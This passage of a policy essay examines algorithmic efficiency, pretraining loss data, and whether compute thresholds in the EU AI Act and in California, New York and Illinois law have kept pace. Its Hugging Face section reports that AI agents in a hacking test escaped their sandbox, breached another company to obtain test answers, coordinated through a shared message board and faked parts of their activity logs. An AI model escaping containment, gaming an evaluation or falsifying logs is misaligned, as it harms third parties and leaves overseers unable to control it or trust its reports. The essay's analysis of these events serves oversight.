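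Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the baseline. Suppose that developers keep using one design, a transformer that activates only part of its network for each word, and train it with more compute each year. It remains twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, but its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with older recurrent networks, even though the design has not changed. Part of the historical growth rate may therefore result from rising compute budgets, and would disappear if those budgets stopped rising.

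Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks this distortion is small in the figures companies use internally. He is interested in whether AI systems could set off an "intelligence explosion" by improving their own software without extra chips, which would make compute a much weaker constraint. Forecasts of such an explosion depend on how fast efficiency grows relative to the resources spent on research. If rising compute causes part of the measured efficiency growth, the forecasts are too high.

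*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with its 2026 methods at the old budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5. The correction is small because the company's compute only tripled between the two measurements, whereas academic studies compare methods across a millionfold range.

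Davidson's argument covers a leading company whose budget stops growing, but not a laboratory that was always small. In another of his invented examples, a new design makes compute 4 times as effective at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as effective at 10^20. A company with 10^25 FLOP can then do what used to take 4 × 10^25, while a university with 10^20 can do only what used to take 1.1 × 10^20. The university's disadvantage grows from 100,000-fold to about 364,000-fold.

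Headline rates of efficiency improvement overstate what small developers gain, but not how fast a regulator's compute threshold goes out of date. The saving depends on the scale of the capability a developer wants to reach, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP concerns capabilities at the top of the range, where scale-dependent methods save the most. If a dangerous capability took 10^26 FLOP with the old methods and the new design needs a quarter of the compute at that scale, it now takes 2.5 × 10^25. University laboratories still can't afford that, but a well-funded company whose training runs are just below the threshold can.

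### How much compute it takes to find a better method

Researchers also need compute to discover efficient methods, because they test ideas by training models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces 36 pretraining innovations in two leading open-weight model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to the papers that introduced them. It also estimates the total operations used in each paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

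Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which a single A100 running at full speed could match in a day and a half. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations. Most of these nine were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model, although some needed many chips for a short test.

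Barnett next asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. Capping them at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100 chips. He concludes that such caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

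His count gives every innovation the same weight. The MIT figures suggest that, at 2023 budgets, the transformer improved efficiency more than all the others together, and it was among the cheapest to develop. Weighting the innovations by importance would therefore strengthen his conclusion about the past.

The study also makes research appear to need less compute than it does. Published papers rarely report failed experiments or the later work of checking that a method still helps at full size, and they leave out what leading companies discover and keep secret. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and the typical hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might slow research, although Barnett notes that researchers under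 a cap would probably find ways to run experiments with less compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about restrictions. It argues that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. The two findings are compatible if a small team can invent a good method but only a large run can show how good it is. A rival short of chips could then still make progress by copying methods that a richer company had tested and published. This would be much harder if the leaders kept their results secret, because the rival would have to find out for itself which of its ideas were worth scaling up.

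### Reinforcement learning and capability at constant loss

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much of the leading companies' progress came from pretraining. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave the same data for Claude models. Both papers discuss whether companies should use loss to set limits on AI development, but their data also help to separate the sources of progress.

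To calculate the loss, a developer takes text the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each word, or fragment of a word, that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a probability of about 40%.

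The table shows these losses alongside two versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, one calculated by Anthropic and the other published by Epoch AI. The index combines results from many tests into one score. The losses and Anthropic's scores are from Kaplan's charts, as reported in the Chinese technology news service 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code and Anthropic used different text, so losses are comparable only within each company.

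| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

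Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's loss barely changed, but the capability score rose by about 20 points. For comparison, Epoch AI scores GPT-4o less than three points above the original GPT-4, which came out fourteen months earlier. The scores are uncertain by several points, especially for the older models, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The three Claude models show the same pattern to a lesser degree.

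Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI instead scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten, then quietly retired the model, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored at least ten points less.

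Some of what looks like better efficiency in pretraining is compute used at other stages. o3's reinforcement learning took compute, but OpenAI has not published how much. The newer models also used more compute during the tests. Epoch AI ran o1 and o3 at their "high" setting, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) for reasoning.

The change was large enough to show up across the industry. Epoch AI finds that the best available score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread still active in late 2026, that OpenAI accounted for that acceleration. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up both companies' progress, and that Anthropic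 reached it later. The data are sparse, and others credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with research. If the blogger is right, even a rival with plenty of chips needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method whose existence was public.

### The sudden fall in loss during 2026

Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's loss reached 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 with an unreleased model in November. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 through three versions of Claude Sonnet, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026, 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 with an unreleased model in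 November.

It is hard to tell whether this was an efficiency shock, because a developer can lower loss with better methods, more compute or both. Raschka wrote that he would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one. Another pseudonymous commentator, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research in larger runs. If so, the sevenfold acceleration would be a period of catching up and would not last.

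Measurement error is another possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

Anthropic provides more direct evidence for better algorithms. It says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now dominates capability growth. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, machine-generated training data and reinforcement learning. Both statements come from a company with an interest in the rules, but the admission about compute is more credible because it gives competitors useful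 information.

Capability has not risen as sharply as loss has fallen. On Anthropic's version of the index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and the unreleased November model 186.3, against 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Anthropic tested its own models in more favourable conditions. These are large gains on 2025, but METR found no acceleration in capability scores to match the faster fall in OpenAI's loss. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesised in December that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output when they reason at length.

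Loss was therefore a poor guide to capability in both periods. From 2024 to 2025 it hardly moved while capability rose quickly, and in 2026 OpenAI's loss fell much faster than capability scores would lead one to expect. An official who relied on loss alone would have seen stagnation in the first period and might have overestimated the change in the second. Rosen described the same danger in armies that measure the wrong thing.

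### Inference compute and the growth of training

When European officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of the compute used in training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use significant compute to generate training data, build the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, and train for reasoning, none of which is included in a count of pretraining FLOP.

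Reasoning models need much more compute for inference. A model that produces 64,000 tokens on a hard problem uses at least 64 times as much compute as one that answers in 1,000. An organisation with enough chips for a million short answers a day could produce fewer than 16,000 long ones. A rival that copies or steals such a model still needs a large stock of chips to run it at its best on many problems at once.

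For the same reason, inference may preserve some of compute's value as a means of control. *The Closing Window* suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of inference, running it at that scale may be feasible only in large data centres that governments already monitor. But the cost of running a given model also falls as methods improve, so this protection may be temporary.

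*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. The estimate predates most of the shift to reinforcement learning, and leading companies rarely publish how much compute their newest runs use, so current growth could be faster or slower. If the estimate still holds and efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, and extra hardware and spending account for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Their share is 38% if efficiency grows tenfold a year and 26% if it grows sixtyfold. Compute therefore has a substantial role even at the highest published estimate of efficiency gains, and its true role is larger if some of those gains appear only because budgets are rising.

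### When efficiency replaces compute and when it adds to its value

Once somebody has reached a capability, efficiency gains let others reach it with less compute. Even at the MIT team's relatively low estimate of 2.1-fold a year, the compute needed would fall from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 in about three years. At the higher estimates, it would take months. Developers with moderate budgets benefit most, because they can afford runs large enough to use the new methods. Very small laboratories benefit less in their own training, though they can still download an open-weight model.

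Efficiency seems to make compute more valuable at the leading edge, but the evidence is weaker. The transformer clearly brought larger gains at larger scale, and reasoning models gave companies new ways to use compute, both in reinforcement learning and when people use the model. Yet many improvements since 2017 appear to have helped large and small models equally, and Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, the leaders' advantage comes increasingly from the thousands of experiments they can run, and less from the size of their final training run. A law based on the size of individual training runs would not capture that advantage, though a count of a country's chips still would.

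A lead in compute therefore helps a developer reach each new capability first, but rivals could match that capability in four years or little more than one. None of the data on loss or capability shows a developer with few chips repeatedly reaching new capabilities before the leaders.

Officials got this information in stages. Ho and colleagues published their estimate in March 2024, and after that a government could have known that any fixed compute threshold would probably be about three times too high after a year. By the end of 2024, o1's test results had shown that capability could jump without a comparable advance in pretraining. Company data confirming that OpenAI's pretraining loss had hardly changed between GPT-4o and o1 came out only in November and December 2026.

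## How well legal compute thresholds have kept up

California, New York and Illinois have all adopted a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure President Biden introduced by executive order in October 2023, despite early evidence of rapid efficiency gains. The European Union settled on 10^25 a few weeks after that order and has kept it. An unchanged threshold does not by itself prove doctrinal lag. But in 2026 a group of AI agents broke into another company's servers, and no American law clearly required their developer to report it. California then had to decide which part of its law was at fault.

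### Where the numbers came from and what they trigger

Under Biden's order, a company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations only had to report to the Department of Commerce on the training, its protection of the finished parameters against theft, and the results of its safety tests. It did not need permission. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a comparison of these laws by an American think tank, notes that no model on the market had crossed the threshold when the order set it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to cross it, in February 2025. The drafters evidently wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. As Hooker complained, they never explained why that generation should begin at 10^26.

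The European threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is ten times lower and has greater legal consequences. Outside estimates say that GPT-4, the leading model while legislators were negotiating the AI Act, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold covered the best models already on sale. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Otherwise, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

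California's legislature first passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024. The threshold combined 10^26 FLOP with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, with the same 10^26 FLOP threshold. Its general approach came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom had convened, who wanted companies to disclose how they manage risk and the state to check those disclosures.

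California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. According to the law firm O'Melveny, these larger developers must regularly assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally and send the results to California's Office of Emergency Services, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

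New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law originally applied only to models that cost at least $100 million in computing and to models distilled from larger ones. In March 2026 the state replaced both provisions with California's wording. Dropping the cost test widened the law, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP already cost only about $70 million in 2024. But the change also narrowed the law by removing the distillation provision, the only one aimed at developers who get a capability cheaply by copying it.

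| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties above the threshold | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Give the federal government information on training, security and test results | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each model; larger companies also publish a safety framework and report internal risks | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
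| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's | 72 hours |

The states seem to have copied the figure so that companies would face one definition instead of several. That is a sensible reason for choosing a number, but it does not depend on reassessing which models are dangerous. A draft federal bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, uses the same figure.

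### Who may change the numbers

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three more months. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. In August 2026, two years after the Act became law, the Center for Data Innovation still gave the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations.

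Biden's order let the commerce secretary redefine, without a vote, which models companies had to report. The department kept the 10^26 threshold when it proposed detailed rules in September 2024. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which also didn't require a vote.

SB 53 originally included a similar power. The version described in a July 2025 analysis for a California Assembly committee let the state's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, so that the law would keep pace with technology. According to a later Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it "to address opposition concerns" by removing the attorney general's power, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

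SB 53 still requires California's Department of Technology to give advice, but the department cannot change the compute threshold itself. The Governor of California (2025) announced that the department would recommend updates to the law every year, and a bill analysis from the California Legislature dates the first advice on the law's scope to 2027. SB 53 also directs the department to favour definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler recommended training compute for these two qualities, so the department is more likely to suggest a new compute threshold than a different measure.

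SB 1047 would have gone further than either version of SB 53. The text published by the California Legislature would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, starting by January 2027. California has twice considered letting officials change the threshold without new legislation, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 and a compromise removed the power from SB 53. As enacted, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules on a narrower point, whether to accept federal incident reporting standards that are at least as strict as the state's.

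The Californian and European powers differ mainly in speed. Californian bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the department recommends a lower threshold early in 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, the new number would normally apply from January 2028. That would be 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53, and more than four years after Biden's order introduced the figure. If efficiency triples every year, reaching the same capability would by then take about a twelfth of the compute it took when SB 53 was signed, and about a hundredth of what it took in October 2023. A European revision that took nine months would fall behind by a factor of only 2.3.

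The European Commission and the US commerce secretary both had a quick procedure for changing their compute thresholds, but neither changed them. The Commission has had less reason to hurry because its threshold started ten times lower. Illinois and New York set their thresholds in statute, so changing them takes another act.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the company switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models, which were set up as AI agents to pursue a task over many steps on their own, found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to escape. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share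 open-weight models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. METR investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

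OpenAI made these disclosures voluntarily. At a hearing of the California assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Even if it had, the public might not have found out, because the enacted law (California Legislature, *CA SB53*) exempts incident reports from the state's public records act.

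### Which legal test the break-in failed

SB 53 requires a developer to report an event only if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train and the event was a "critical safety incident". Snow's word "threshold" could refer to either condition. So could the word "thresholds" as used by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, when she said that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" at the time it passed. If she meant compute, she was wrong about at least one company, since Grok 3 had crossed 10^26 operations seven months before Newsom signed the bill. Mission Local understood her to mean the level of threat that makes an incident reportable, which fits the facts better.

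Arnold and Llerena's legal analysis also points to the definition of an incident, which it examines in detail without mentioning the compute threshold. The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Depending on the category, this ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused no injuries and little financial loss.

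The remaining category covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so deception is now easier to establish than it was in July.

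SB 53 excludes tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably falls outside the exclusion. They regard catastrophic risk as the hardest element to satisfy, because a small data theft is far from the mass casualties the statute describes.

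The break-in therefore did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, probably because it did not meet the catastrophic risk element. Mission Local doesn't report which element Snow had in mind. The compute condition is not quite settled either, since OpenAI does not publish how much computation its models take. But the Office of Emergency Services defended the law to Mission Local by arguing that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That argument concerns the kind of incident, so a different compute threshold would not have addressed it.

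Arnold and Llerena criticise the definition's circularity. A government collects incident reports to find out whether a new kind of behaviour makes a catastrophe more likely, but SB 53 requires a developer to report the behaviour only after the developer has established that it does. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from January 2027.

There were other cases besides the break-in. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. They conclude that no such incident had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November.

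Europe had a similar problem with a lower compute threshold. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI may not have had to report it, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out a hack that causes no deaths, infrastructure damage or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

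Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. That bill defined incidents more broadly, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. However, such an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument as under SB 53. Wiener was running for Congress on his AI safety record and had a reason to make the stronger claim. SB 1047's requirement for yearly outside audits might have made more difference than its reporting rule.

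### California's response

Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported on 22 August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Some people doubted its motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, mentions a critic who thought tougher rules could hold back competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motives, Snow had confirmed the gap in the law twelve days before Chen's report.

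On 18 September, California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes. He asked them to consider placing independent auditors inside the largest companies, having outsiders verify the companies' safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous models. He also asked for a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the ones companies had recently disclosed. The order did not mention the compute threshold.

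Outside researchers were recommending similar changes. On the day of the order, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposed mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

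The agencies' recommendations appeared two days later. As Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, lists them, the state would:

- widen incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours;
- license auditors, and consider assigning them to companies so that companies no longer choose their own;
- gain the power to order an emergency shutdown;
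- make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research, and be able to limit that automation.

The last of these would be a new use of compute in law, because it would measure the resources behind a company's research rather than the size of one training run. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Such standards could reach developers below the current threshold. Neither summary of the recommendations mentions changing the 10^26 threshold.

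California took less than a month from OpenAI's disclosure to acknowledge the gap, and four months to produce a plan. Turning the plan into law will take longer. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them from January. Without an urgency vote, new rules passed in 2027 would bind companies from January 2028, a year and a half after the break-in.

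### Frontier models below 10^26

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a December post by Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders. Some of those models were at the frontier. McCandlish didn't give totals for each model, so outsiders cannot tell how far below that threshold each one fell.

His statement points to a gap in SB 53 that a wider definition of incidents would not close. Anthropic is probably still subject to the law, because a company comes under it once it has trained even one model above the threshold, and "most" suggests that some of Anthropic's models were. But the main duties apply to particular models, so SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report on a Claude model below 10^26, though it can do so voluntarily. If such a model escaped from a test and attacked another company, a wider definition would not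 make the incident reportable unless the state also extended the law to smaller models.

An earlier version of SB 53 might have covered this case. The later California Assembly analysis lists "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the changes that narrowed the bill. A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The change implies that a previous draft covered at least some models below the threshold, and legislators removed them to satisfy opponents.

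McCandlish's disclosure is better evidence of lag than any estimate of efficiency growth. The officials who chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023 never tied it to a capability, so nobody can calculate how outdated it has become. But California's legislators meant to regulate frontier models, and according to Anthropic, a leading developer, their definition missed some of these in the law's first year. Anthropic had an interest in the matter because it favoured a lower threshold, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to volunteer that many of its models fell outside the law.

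The European threshold probably still covers these models. They would fall below it only if they had used less than a tenth of the compute in California's threshold, and McCandlish did not claim that they used so little.

### The defence of the existing thresholds

Heim and Koessler's argument for using the threshold as a first filter holds up in the Hugging Face case, because identifying OpenAI did not require a better threshold. Google, Meta and Anthropic, which have also had incidents, are just as easy to identify. In these cases California knew whom to regulate but had not required them to report the right things. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 in January 2026 would have applied the same defective reporting rule to more models.

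The argument is weaker on what should happen after the compute filter. Heim and Koessler wanted the filter to lead to tests, but SB 53 relies mostly on documents that developers write themselves. Moses points out that California does not require any AI laboratory to be audited. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 set up a certification system and a public register for auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

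Thresholds also spare small developers, as their supporters intended. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies, and reports a worry that some might keep their training runs just under 10^26 or arrange their business to stay below $500 million in revenue. Because of the revenue test, legislators could lower the compute threshold without putting the heaviest duties on a university or a start-up. But the number of models above even the current threshold is rising, and the Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's threshold could therefore miss some efficient frontier models while covering many models that are no longer exceptional.

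In response to criticism, Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a fuller version of this defence. Governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. On this view, the law is a first step, and the question of which companies it should cover is still open.

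The defence is fair to a law less than a year old, and California's quick response in 2026 supports it. But the law was intended to gather evidence, and it did not require a report of the most informative incident of its first year. Officials learned about the incident because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI chose to explain it. The state re-examined the incident definition within weeks because a failure had drawn attention to it, but no comparable event has forced a review of the compute threshold. SB 53 does not require officials to consider whether 10^26 is still the right figure until the Department of Technology's first annual advice, due in 2027.

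## How chip export controls and national AI plans have responded

Neither the European Union nor any American state has changed its compute threshold to keep up with better algorithms, but the United States has rewritten its chip export rules many times since 2022. Chip policy faced a very public test in January 2025, when a Chinese company that could not legally buy the best American hardware released a model close to OpenAI's best. Officials in several countries then had to decide what the release meant for their own AI plans.

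### DeepSeek's training costs

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 language model in late December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives a figure of 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours for the full training, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

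The figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments, as DeepSeek disclosed and Lin and Heim later stressed. It also excludes salaries and, because it is a rental price, the cost of buying the chips. Many news reports nevertheless compared it with the whole budgets of American companies.

DeepSeek did not state a FLOP total, but anyone can estimate one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that activates only part of the network for each token (in this case, 37 billion parameters). It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

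C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar total, 2.9 × 10^24, and calculates that it would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close enough to DeepSeek's own figure to make that figure believable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on slightly better chips, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates Llama's performance as no better than V3's. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3, which accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold difference in chip-hours.

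Meta deliberately chose a simple design for Llama, so the elevenfold saving within five months of its release overstates the efficiency shock. GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and came out 21 months before V3, is a fairer comparison. If efficiency triples every year, matching GPT-4 should have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2024. V3 took slightly more than that but was better than the original GPT-4, so it was on the existing trend or somewhat ahead of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made much the same argument at the time, though he also wanted stricter export controls.

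R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, got far more attention. DeepSeek built this reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to V3. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in maths and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek later said this extra training cost $294,000, again excluding the research behind it.

Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100, to comply with the first American controls. It calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly. DeepSeek-AI describes ways to keep the chips calculating while data moves between them. These methods are some of the best evidence for the Brookings claim that scarcity made Chinese engineers efficient, although any company that trains such a model across thousands of chips faces a similar bottleneck. V3 is weaker evidence that export controls had failed, because the United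 States had allowed sales of the H800 until October 2023.

On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company. Investors seem to have reasoned that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. But Meta and Microsoft, two of the largest buyers, both kept to plans to spend $60 billion or more that year, mostly on data centres.

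President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two days later, Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had got around the export controls, and he promised to enforce them more strictly. He blamed R1's success on weak enforcement and did not question the assumption that AI progress depends on access to chips.

### Nine changes to American chip rules

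The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has made or announced most of these changes.

| Date | Change | What it mainly answered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences needed to sell the best AI chips, including the A100 and H100, to China | Start of the policy |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to the A800 and H800, and to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Loophole |
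| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for most of the world | Loophole |
| April 2025 | Licences needed for the H20 | Possibly the growth of inference |
| May 2025 | Government stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Commercial and diplomatic pressure |
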